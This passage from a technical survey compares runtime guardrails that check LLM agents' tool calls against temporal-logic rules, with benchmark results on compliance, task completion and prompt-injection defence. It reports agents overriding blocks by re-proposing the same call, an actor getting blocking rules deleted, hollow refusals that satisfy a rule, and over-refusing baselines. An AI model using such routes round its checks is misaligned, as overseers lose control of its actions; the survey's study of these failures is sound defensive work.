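A checker compares each proposed action with automata built from the rules. When it rejects an action, it returns the rule that the action would break and prompts the actor for another action. Because the critic can make mistakes, the system deletes any rule that blocks the actor more than a set number of times. It also falls back to a minimal hand-written set if the rules together forbid every action in some state, and the critic later revises the rest.

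On 100 household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate of the existing planner InnerMonologue from 47% to 72%. LogicGuard's critic worked on the failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, InnerMonologue obtained a diamond in four of five runs without the critic and in all five with it. The average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. Another planner, SayCan, went from no successes in five runs to five.

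Gokhale and colleagues write that using LTL "guarantees shielding of the LLM from unsafe or inefficient behavior". The checker enforces the current rules, but the critic may not have written the rule that matters, and the actor can get a rule deleted by repeatedly proposing actions that it blocks. In the experiments, the critic wrote all the LTL rules. An "unsafe" action was one that the game rejected, so the results are little evidence of whether the method prevents serious harm.

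The paper's one theorem states that a run of N steps can yield at most N rules if every state must keep at least one permitted action. The proof tacitly assumes at most one condition for each observed state, although many conditions can hold in the same state. Even with that assumption stated, the theorem would not show that the rules are correct.

### One proposed call in AgentLTL

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez released in July 2026, uses one set of rules to train models, score finished traces and check calls before they run. Its rules are in first-order LTL, so they can require, for example, that the agent write back every file it reads.

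The language also has built-in predicates for comparing calls. For example, `Before(a, b)` holds if the first call to tool `a` comes before the first call to tool `b`. The benchmark has six kinds of rule, which restrict things such as the order, arguments and number of calls. All six use these predicates and none needs `G`, `F` or `W`, so the experiments make little use of the temporal operators even though they test rules about order.

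Before a call runs, AgentLTL checks only the rules it classes as enforceable. A rule is enforceable if at least one prefix breaks it whatever follows:

`there is a prefix u such that, for every continuation v, the trace uv violates the rule`

This condition is weaker than safety, which requires *every* violation to show in some prefix. The rule "authenticate before reading an order, and eventually send a confirmation" is enforceable because reading too early breaks it permanently, but it is not a safety rule because no prefix can show that the confirmation will never come.

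Suppose the agent in the camera example has made one failed lookup and now proposes `get_order_details`. The rule is `¬read W auth`, and a developer has defined `read` and `auth` as custom predicates. The check goes as follows:

1. AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the end of the recorded prefix without running it. The candidate trace now contains the failed lookup and the order request.
2. It evaluates the facts. `auth` is false at both steps, and `read` is true at the second.
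3. It tests for a definite violation. Nothing that happens later can put an authentication before this read, so every continuation violates the rule.
4. It applies the severity level that the developer chose for the rule. Under the level called "block and warn", it withholds the call and sends the model a warning.

If the model repeats the lookup with the right email address, that call passes, `auth` becomes true, and the order request passes afterwards. If it asks for a different order without authenticating, AgentLTL blocks the call again. But if its next call repeats the blocked request with the same arguments, AgentLTL treats this as a deliberate override and runs it, so the agent reads the order without having authenticated anyone.

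Elkoussy and Perez write that a call executes "only if no enforceable constraint is definitively violated". This is true of the stricter level, "soft block", which has no override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It is not true of "block and warn", where a model can override the block by insisting on the call. In their experiments, models did this in 3,224 of about 135,000 interventions, or 2.4%.

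### The cost of a refusal

The same experiments show what refusals do to an agent's work. Elkoussy and Perez had seven models carry out 12 kinds of procedure using simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. "Compliance" is the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies:

`compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ weight of all rules)`

"Accuracy" is the share of runs with the correct final answer. Each cell below gives compliance and then accuracy, in percent.

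| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 / 32.5 | 71.7 / 30.0 | 62.3 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 / 50.8 | 96.1 / 91.1 | 87.7 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 / 43.3 | 82.9 / 40.3 | 79.9 / 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 / 55.6 | 86.7 / 78.6 | 53.0 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 / 98.9 | 89.6 / 84.2 | 93.7 / 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 / 94.4 | 82.3 / 71.1 | 73.9 / 64.4 |
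| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 / 82.8 | 89.1 / 76.7 | 72.4 / 59.7 |

Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved greatly. The other five became less accurate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 23 points. Soft block reduced accuracy for every model, because a run that ends early cannot recover. Elkoussy and Perez add that in real use, stopping halfway through a transaction may itself cause harm.

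Training may partly avoid this drawback by making violations rarer. In one experiment, half of the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B, came from compliance, and the other half came from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, the model's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 62.8% to 80.3%. Because the reward had several parts, these gains can't be attributed to the compliance reward alone.

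An agent can also score highly without giving useful answers. One rule for questions about software required every file or function named in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had read, so an answer that named no files or functions satisfied it automatically. When Qwen3.5-397B was given a stricter prompt to rely only on what it had read, 91.7% of its answers that satisfied the rule were refusals.

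### Assumptions and duties in a contract

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues released in September 2026, is the only one of the six systems whose rules formally separate the agent's failures from failures in its environment. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In their example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent makes refunds only within the authorized limit.

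Here, "guarantee" is a technical term for a duty the agent has when the assumption holds, and the agent may fail to meet it.

The facts also fall into two groups. Tool calls, their arguments and their number belong to the agent, while tool results, user input and permissions belong to the environment. Assumptions may refer only to the environment's facts. If an assumption fails permanently, the contract no longer binds the agent. If the guarantee fails permanently while the assumption may still hold, the agent is at fault.

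This division resembles the one between controllable and uncontrollable events, but ContrAgent uses it to assign fault rather than to plan ahead. In the payment example, the environment controls approval and settlement, and the agent controls scheduling. A developer could write "no settlement before approval" as either the assumption or the guarantee. If the bank settles without approval, ContrAgent faults the environment if the rule is an assumption and the agent if it is a guarantee. Either way, it allows the scheduling call, because approval could still come before settlement.

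When ContrAgent refuses a call, it can block the call, redirect the agent to a safe alternative, or refer the decision to a human. It also tells the model which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do instead, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. If a contract requires a particular tool on the next step, ContrAgent prompts the model to call that tool and rejects anything else.

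The paper tests this on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The tasks include both requests that the procedures permit and requests that they forbid.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
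| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judge both achieved safety largely by refusing too much. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's safety score fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell to 68%, because finishing a task still depends on the model. Its contracts also have limited coverage and caught only 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. The paper attributes the misses to missing rules rather than wrong labels, since correcting the most influential label raised the catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

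On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, ContrAgent checked recorded runs instead of live ones. Without any component to detect injected text, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. An existing defence that uses a language model to filter the available tools allowed only 6.84% of attacks at the same completion rate, but it added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. ContrAgent read each task's legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solution, information that a deployed system might not have. A version that learned from the attacks reduced their success rate to 0.79%, but it was tested on those same attacks.

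Across all the models tested, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, so a system that checks only tool calls cannot stop them. Some made the agent give a harmful answer in text.

ContrAgent's definitions require it to refuse a call as soon as the call makes a violation permanent. Its software, however, uses progression and reports a violation only when the rewritten formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen after the violation first becomes certain. For example, a formula that both requires and forbids a ticket is impossible to satisfy, but the software may not yet have reduced it to "false".

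### When the word "guarantee" is justified

Checking each call before it runs can guarantee that no call that breaks a rule will run, whichever model proposes it, if three conditions hold: only a call can break the rule, the labels are correct when the check runs, and nothing can override a refusal. For safety rules of this kind, solving a game would lead to the same refusals. The rule against reading an order before authentication meets the first condition, so a soft block in AgentLTL can guarantee compliance with it if the other two also hold.

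The labels are harder to assign when a rule depends on a call's result. Suppose a rule forbids retrieving a file that contains medical data, but the agent cannot tell what a file contains until it opens it. ContrAgent can check the result and withhold it from the model, but Xiao and colleagues note that this does not undo what the tool has already done. Withholding the result may be enough when the tool reads a file, but not when it sends money.

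Refusing actions cannot guarantee that an agent fulfills its obligations. The safety chip can stop the robot from declaring its task finished while the fridge is open, and ContrAgent can remind an agent at the end of a session that it still owes a confirmation. Neither can ensure that the model then acts. AgentSpec could run the missing action itself if a developer wrote a rule that triggers when the agent tries to finish, but the action might still fail.

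### The four questions applied

None of these systems solves a game. The table gives the answers to the four questions for the five systems with published algorithms. The 2024 security analyzer also checks each action as the model proposes it, and its published description includes no computation over future events.

| System | Models events it cannot refuse? | Computes a winning region? | Blocks calls that break nothing yet? | Can report that no enforcer exists? |
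|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | No | No | Only if the rules can no longer all be met | No, but it can abort a run |
| AgentSpec | Only as triggers | No | Only if a rule says so | No |
| LogicGuard | No | No | Only if a rule says so | No, but it notices states with no permitted action |
| AgentLTL | No | No | Only if a violation is already certain | No |
| ContrAgent | Yes, to assign fault | No | Only if a violation is already certain | No, but it finds contradictory rules |

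The safety chip does something close to looking ahead when it searches its automaton for a path to an accepting state. But one path is enough, even though that path may require particular moves by the environment. In the payment example, the path after scheduling is "approve, then settle", so the chip would allow the agent to schedule the payment even though the bank could settle it before it is approved.

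LogicGuard's description of planning looks even more like a game. Gokhale and colleagues draw a graph with two kinds of node: states, where the actor chooses an action, and state-action pairs, which lead to the next state. A solver could work backwards from the unsafe states. But they note that the graph is exponentially large, and rely on the language model to find a good path instead. Their critic could learn to forbid scheduling an unapproved payment, but it writes rules only from what it has observed, so it would probably learn this after a payment had already gone wrong.

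Before the agent starts, ContrAgent tests whether at least one trace satisfies all the assumptions and guarantees together. If none does, it identifies the smallest sets of conflicting rules. The test is for satisfiability, whereas a solver tests realizability. The payment rule passes because the trace "schedule, approve, settle" satisfies it. The ticket-booking rules also pass, because a customer can pay, receive the ticket and never cancel. During the run, ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would allow the cancellation that the safety chip's single automaton would refuse.

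## Systems that restrict what the model can generate

After its tool call is refused, a language model can propose the same call again. A program that intervenes while the model is still writing can prevent this. The model writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one. In constrained decoding, an outside program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others before the draw. Engineers call this masking. The program can also check several tokens after the model writes them and, if they fail, erase them and have the model try again from an earlier point.

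Most constrained decoding enforces a format, such as valid JSON. Libraries such as llguidance, Outlines and XGrammar do this, according to *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), and on a laptop the token mask usually adds work at every step. Temporal rules need more than a grammar because the same text can be legal or illegal depending on what the tools have returned, as Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) point out in *Stateful CARS*. For example, `get_order_details` is always a well-formed tool name, but the agent may use it only after a successful lookup.

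### What a mask does to the model's choices

A mask usually permits a token if at least one valid completion remains. This keeps the text valid but can distort the relative probabilities of valid texts. Suppose a model begins 90% of its plans with action A and 10% with action B. Only 1% of the plans that begin with A obey the rules, while all of those that begin with B do. Of 1,000 plans written without a mask, 109 would obey the rules, and only nine of those would begin with A. With a mask, about 900 of 1,000 plans would still begin with A, because A has some valid completions, and the mask would then force each of them to end in a valid way. Every plan would obey the rules, but most would be plans the model was very unlikely to write without the mask.

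Shihab and colleagues remove this distortion by computing how likely each action is to lead to a valid run, but the number of histories they have to examine can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates that likelihood with a small statistical model trained on the language model's output. On 100 simulated household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B completed none by itself. With Meta-Ctrl, all 100 of its plans ran to the end and 47 completed the task. If no plan can meet a task's constraints, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format. It looks ahead to the end of the plan, but the model finishes the plan before the robot moves, so the calculation doesn't include anything that happens during execution.

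### Voting on a formula, then masking a plan

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, ICRA 2025) uses temporal rules to mask the steps of a robot's plan. It first translates an English command into LTL. A language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of the command, and a second model, trained for translation, writes ten formulas for each. A tool called Spot groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, and SELP takes a formula from the largest group, a method Wu and colleagues call equivalence voting.

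In one example, a user says the step after visiting A must be a visit to B. Most of the samples contain `G(A → X B)`, which is correct. One contains `F(A ∧ F B)`, which requires the robot to visit A and later B, and the vote discards it. Voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for robot-arm commands. The method works best when mistakes differ from one sample to the next. If a command is ambiguous, most of the 200 formulas may share the same misreading, and the vote will then select it.

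SELP then compiles the chosen formula into a Büchi automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, an alphabet Σ of facts, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which gives the possible next states for each state and set of facts. A Büchi automaton reads infinite runs and accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. A robot's plan is finite, so Wu and colleagues accept it if the automaton reaches an accepting state. They describe their rules as co-safe, meaning that every run that satisfies a rule has a finite prefix that guarantees the rule is satisfied, whatever follows. Strictly speaking, `G(A → X B)` is not co-safe, because a later visit to A could always break it. Such rules work here only because the plan ends, as runs do in LTLf.

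After the model writes an action, SELP moves the automaton to its next state. If no path from that state leads to an accepting state, SELP sets the action's probability to zero and draws again. In one example, a rule forbids visiting landmark A before landmark B. After writing "Goto", the model assigns probabilities of 0.75 to A, 0.19 to B and 0.04 to D. It draws A, which puts the automaton in a state that cannot lead to an accepting one. SELP therefore removes A and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 0.25, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

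The safety chip applies the same test, but the model may repeat a rejected action. With SELP it cannot repeat it at that step.

### How much of SELP's safety comes from training

Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 drone tasks and 500 robot-arm tasks, each with one to five constraints. The drone had to visit rooms in a simulated building, and the arm had to move coloured blocks from racks into boxes. For the planner, they fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a small model from 2023, on tens of thousands of example plans. They made these examples by searching the automata for plans that obeyed the rules, simulating those plans and keeping the fastest.

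A plan counts as safe if it finishes the task and obeys every constraint. Flight time is in simulator steps, averaged over safe plans.

| Planner | Drone: safe | Drone: flight time | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 5.2% | 788 | 1.2 s | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 725 | 2.2 s | 30.8% |
| Safety chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 772 | 28.1 s | 73.2% |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 762 | 140.7 s | 74.0% |
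| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 968 | 10.1 s | 81.4% |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 541 | 2.9 s | 69.6% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 582 | 6.4 s | 93.6% |

On the drone tasks, fine-tuning without a mask produced slightly more safe plans than a mask without fine-tuning. On the arm tasks, the mask alone produced more. Without fine-tuning, the planner's main problem on the drone tasks was failing to finish them. It completed only 84.6%, even with the constraints ignored. The mask prevents constraint violations but does little to help a weak planner complete a task. It also lengthened flights by about 8%, because it sometimes removed the route that the fine-tuned model would otherwise have generated.

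The full system completed every drone task, so the 4.8% of plans that were unsafe must have broken a constraint. Wrong translations probably explain most of these violations, since the mask excludes plans that violate the formula. Exhaustive search lost points because it often ran past the 300-second limit.

Wu and colleagues model the robot's world as a function that maps each state and action to one next state. The model has no uncontrollable events, so the planner chooses every step and needs only one path to an accepting state to exist. For an agent that uses tools, some steps may depend on what a tool returns.

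### Agent-C's rules in first-order logic

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025 and which was on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies this kind of control to tool calls. Developers write its rules with a few predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂)` | Every call to P that meets φ₁ comes after a call to Q that meets φ₂ | safety |
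| `After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂)` | Every call to P that meets φ₁ comes before a call to Q that meets φ₂ | obligation |
| `Forall(P, φ)` | Every call to P meets φ | safety |
| `Exists(P, φ)` | At least one call to P meets φ | obligation |

A fifth predicate, `Seq`, requires two calls in a given order, and developers can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not". The conditions φ can compare arguments and read values from the tools' databases. In `Before`, φ₂ can also refer to the output of the earlier call. No condition may refer to the output of the call that Agent-C is checking or of any later call.

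Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can state that something holds for every step or for some step. Write Tₜ for the tool that the agent calls at step t, xₜ for its arguments and yₜ for its output. Leaving out database values, `Before` becomes

`for every t: if Tₜ = P and φ₁(xₜ), then there is a t′ < t with Tₜ′ = Q and φ₂(xₜ′, yₜ′, xₜ)`

`After` has the same form but requires t′ > t and does not refer to outputs. Another formula fixes the tool, arguments, database values and output at each step so far. Later steps are unconstrained, except that the run must eventually end and stay ended.

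For each candidate call, Agent-C tests whether

`rules ∧ recorded trace ∧ candidate call`

is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values for the free steps makes the whole formula true. It passes this query to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false facts. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can make the call and still end the run in at least one way that obeys all the rules.

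### An order request goes to the solver

A `Before` rule applies to Sofia Li's request to return a camera. In this rule, P is `get_order_details`, Q is `find_user_id_by_email`, and φ₂ requires that the lookup found a user and that the order exists and belongs to that user.

1. The trace is empty, and the model writes `get_order_details` with Li's order number. The formula places this call at step 0, so the rule requires a lookup at an earlier step. There is none, whatever happens afterwards. The formula is unsatisfiable, and Agent-C discards the call.
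2. The model writes a lookup instead. The rule places no condition on lookups, and the solver can satisfy the formula by ending the run at step 1. Agent-C runs the call and adds its output to the trace.
3. The model writes `get_order_details` again. If the lookup returned Li's user ID and the database lists her as the owner, t′ = 0 satisfies the rule, and the call runs. If the lookup failed, or the order belongs to someone else, the formula is again unsatisfiable.

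The third step shows why the database values matter. In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, a user authenticated correctly and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. An agent guarded by AgentSpec opened the order, while Agent-C discarded the call.

### Sampling a different call

With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probability of every token. It uses a technique from *IterGen* (2024), a framework with functions that generate text up to the end of a chosen grammatical unit or erase text back to its start. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C erases only that argument. Once the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the database values and queries the solver. It accepts the call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so a solver timeout can block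 a permitted call but cannot let a forbidden one through. After a rejection, Agent-C erases the call back to the tool's name and samples again, with penalties that make the same violation less likely.

Agent-C's published algorithm checks only types while a call is unfinished, and applies the temporal rules once the call is complete. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless write that Agent-C can check even part of a call against the policy.

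Commercial providers do not reveal all the token probabilities. For Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore checks each call after the model has written it and sends the full prompt again if the call fails. This mode does not constrain the model while it writes, so Agent-C works much like the systems that check finished proposals. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette et al., 2026) enforces LTL rules on a grammar-learning agent in the same way. Its efficiency rules, which include a time limit and a ban on repeating a test when nothing has changed, made the agent 3.8 times faster.

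Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with reprompting on Qwen3-8B. Both reached 100% conformance, but backtracking completed 42.1% of retail tasks against 36.5% for reprompting, and 39.3% of airline tasks against 36.7%. Backtracking also used up to 40% fewer input tokens and up to 54% fewer output tokens.

### The retail and airline experiments

The main experiments use τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's flight. They compared Agent-C with an agent with no guardrail and, for the open-weight models, with AgentSpec and DynaGuard.

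"Obeyed" is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy (Kamath and colleagues call this conformance). "Completed" is the share in which it also finished the task. "Harm" is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the policy and gave the customer the forbidden result. Each cell gives the retail percentage, then the airline percentage.

| Model and guardrail | Obeyed | Completed | Harm |
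|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7 / 35.3 | 25.5 / 17.3 | 13.7 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 / 69.4 | 9.6 / 17.0 | 19.6 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 / 79.3 | 37.4 / 38.7 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 / 100 | 53.3 / 35.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0 / 70.0 | 76.5 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 / 100 | 80.5 / 43.5 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9 / 71.3 | 71.0 / 38.0 | 3.9 / 2.0 |
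| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 / 100 | 73.6 / 42.8 | 0 / 0 |

Agent-C also scored 100% for obedience and 0% for harm with the smaller Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. According to Kamath and colleagues' conference abstract, it raised average completion on the two domains' ordinary tasks from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. An earlier abstract gave higher figures, which do not match the paper's tables. Part of this gain comes from how completion is defined, because a run that finishes the task but breaks the policy scores zero, and Agent-C turns some of those runs into compliant ones.

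AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B. Its lower obedience may be due less to its lack of temporal operators than to missing information. Kamath and colleagues say that systems like AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the tools' stored data, and the laptop case depended on who owned an order.

The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before any change. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the model calls to record this consent in the trace. Agent-C can ensure that this call comes before a cancellation, but a model could make the call without asking the customer.

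With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Memory use rose by about 3%.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy document, a list of tools and a worked example. Qwen3-8B scored the same on ordinary tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones. Kamath and colleagues judge both versions correct, but Claude's printed rule for reading a customer's profile is weaker. It requires only that some lookup succeeded, while the handwritten rule requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent looked up. Ordinary customers rarely ask for a stranger's profile, so this test was unlikely to expose the difference.

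### What a satisfiable query leaves open

Agent-C's query requires that at least one lawful ending exist, so it covers more than the next call. In the ticket-booking example, Agent-C would therefore refuse the cancellation, as the safety chip would. But the solver can choose the future tool results as well as the future calls, so the query does not test whether the agent can finish lawfully *whatever* the tools return.

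Suppose a shop has two rules. Every return that the agent opens needs a later confirmation email, and the agent may send that email only after the carrier has accepted a shipping label:

`After(open_return, True, send_confirmation, True)`

`Before(send_confirmation, True, request_label, output = "accepted")`

The agent proposes to open a return before requesting a label. Agent-C allows the call because the query is satisfiable: the solver can assume a later label request with the output "accepted". If the carrier then rejects every request, the rules never permit the agent to send the email. The query stays satisfiable after each rejection because the next request might succeed.

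A synthesized controller that can make calls itself would request the label first and open the return only after the carrier had accepted it. Agent-C cannot find this order because it does not account for unhelpful results. Xiao and colleagues also note that Agent-C does not separate assumptions about the environment from the agent's duties. Agent-C can detect rules that contradict each other, because the query then fails even on an empty trace, but it cannot detect rules that an uncooperative carrier could make impossible to meet.

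### When no lawful call turns up

If every attempt fails, Agent-C inserts a call to a tool named `emit_error`. The call adds an error message to the model's context and changes nothing outside the agent. The run continues, and the model may ask the customer for more information, hand the case to a human or fail in the same way again. The theorem about whole runs excludes runs that end with an error status due to unmet obligations, so an unsent confirmation does not contradict it.

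*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the failures remaining after a gate refused wrong bookings were omissions. Masking could go further than refusal, because a mask that allows only one call forces the model to write that call. Agent-C does not use masking this way. *MENTOR* (2026), which derives its token-level shield by solving a game, adds obligations because ordering rules alone would let an agent stop without making the booking.

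### Why 100% conformance needs no game

Kamath and colleagues accurately call Agent-C a "runtime-monitoring framework". The rules in their paper set conditions on a call's arguments, stored data and earlier calls. Only a new call can break such a rule, since no condition may refer to that call's result. `emit_error` ensures that a harmless step is always available. With both properties, a monitor that blocks at the last moment refuses the same calls as a synthesized supervisor.

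Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 therefore both score 100% for conformance. An agent that made no calls would also score 100%, and 0% for harm, so completion is the more informative measure. With Agent-C, completion ranges from 35% to 80%.

These rules also don't require the solver's search over possible futures. If the history and the candidate call obey the rules, the run can end immediately without breaking them, so a program could evaluate the rules on the trace. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that does this without calling a solver during the run. It too reached 100% conformance, over five runs of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

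The guarantee depends on Kamath and colleagues' stated assumption that no other process changes the tools' data. In a real shop, the warehouse might ship an order after Agent-C has read its status as "pending" but before the cancellation runs. The call would then pass the check but still break the policy, unless the cancellation tool rechecked the status.

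## Systems that predict violations from learned or sampled behaviour

Agent-C allows a call if the agent could still finish without breaking the rule, however unlikely that is. A game solver refuses a call if events outside the agent's control could then lead to a violation. A third kind of system estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes when the risk is too high, ideally while the agent can still avoid it. Such a system can accept a small risk that a game solver would reject, but it needs data about how the agent or its surroundings usually behave.

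### ProbGuard's table of transitions

ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Using a Markov chain means assuming that the next state depends only on the present one. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), the first version of the paper, reduces each recorded situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on, and treats each combination of facts as a state.

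Suppose a payment agent's logs contain 200 transitions from the state "Scheduled, unapproved":

| Next state | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, unapproved (no change) | 120 | 0.60 |
| Approved | 72 | 0.36 |
| Settled without approval | 8 | 0.04 |

The rule is again "no settlement before approval". The risk of a violation is 0 once a human has approved the payment and 1 once the bank has settled it without approval. If p is the risk from "Scheduled, unapproved", then

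`p = 0.60 × p + 0.36 × 0 + 0.04 × 1`

which gives p = 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10. The next step carries a risk of only 4%, but the run may stay in the same state and face that risk again, so the total is 10%.

ProbGuard compares this figure with a limit that the user sets. It would intervene at a limit of 5% but let the run continue at 20%. A solver would exclude the state in both cases, because it does not account for how often the bank settles early.

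If the logs contained no early settlements by the bank, simple counting would put the risk at zero. Wang and Sun avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number to the count of every possible transition. With 80 approvals, no early settlements and one added to each count, the estimated risk is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

ProbGuard checks the state the agent has already reached, so a warning helps only if the agent can still avoid the violation. In the paper's microwave example, the estimated risk of a hazard is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. Intervening at that point works because the agent can take the fork out. In the payment example, the warning in "Scheduled, unapproved" comes after the scheduling call, and the agent may be unable to cancel the payment.

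### What ProbGuard prevented and what it cost

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each Markov chain from 30 runs. When the agent's estimated chance of staying safe fell below a minimum, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or asked the model to reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
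| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Reconsider below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting almost eliminated unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Asking the model to reconsider balanced safety and task completion better. AgentSpec's hand-written rules halved the rate of unsafe runs without reducing task completion, and did better than ProbGuard's two most lenient settings on both measures.

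The other experiments used Apollo, an open-source driving system that is not a language model. In the first version of the paper, a monitor with a 30% risk threshold predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, 0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead. With a 70% threshold, it predicted the violation in only one, 0.35 seconds ahead.

The current version adds a test on safe drives. ProbGuard raised no false alarms when the minimum chance of staying safe was 0.3 (equivalent to a risk limit of 70%), but raised them in 75% of cases at 0.5 and in 100% at 0.7. If the driving results carried over between versions, as the household results did, the only setting without false alarms also missed six of the seven violations.

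The estimates for a difficult left turn suggest why. All three driving states that the paper lists have a collision risk between 42% and 57%, even when nothing is ahead of the car. A 30% limit would therefore trigger a warning in all three.

### From Pro2Guard to ProbGuard

The original title was "Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking". The current title replaces "enforcement" and "probabilistic model checking" with "monitoring" and "prediction". The method still runs PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and still intervenes, so the change is mostly in emphasis. It is sensible because asking a model to reconsider does not force it to comply.

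The text changed in more important ways:

- **The threshold.** It was a maximum risk and is now a minimum chance of staying safe. The household results are the same, with 0.1 relabelled as 0.9 and so on.
- **The comparison with AgentSpec.** The current household table leaves out AgentSpec's safety and completion rates. The text still compares the two systems on other grounds, such as a 12.05% saving in tokens.
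- **The completion rate.** The original abstract said that the "reconsider" mode maintained up to 80.4% task completion. The current text explains that the agent completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of the rate without monitoring.
- **The worked example.** The fork in the microwave gave way to a stove left on in an empty kitchen, but the fraction 31/184 appears in both, so it is probably an illustration rather than a measurement.

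The two versions also present the statistical guarantee differently. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk. In the original abstract, Wang and Sun said that PAC bounds helped ensure statistical reliability. In the current version, they calculate that for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the strong form of the guarantee. The experiments used 30, and they now say that formal certification would take more sampling. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would allow an error of 0.1, which is as large as the limit on risk.

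### How ShieldAgent weighs its rules

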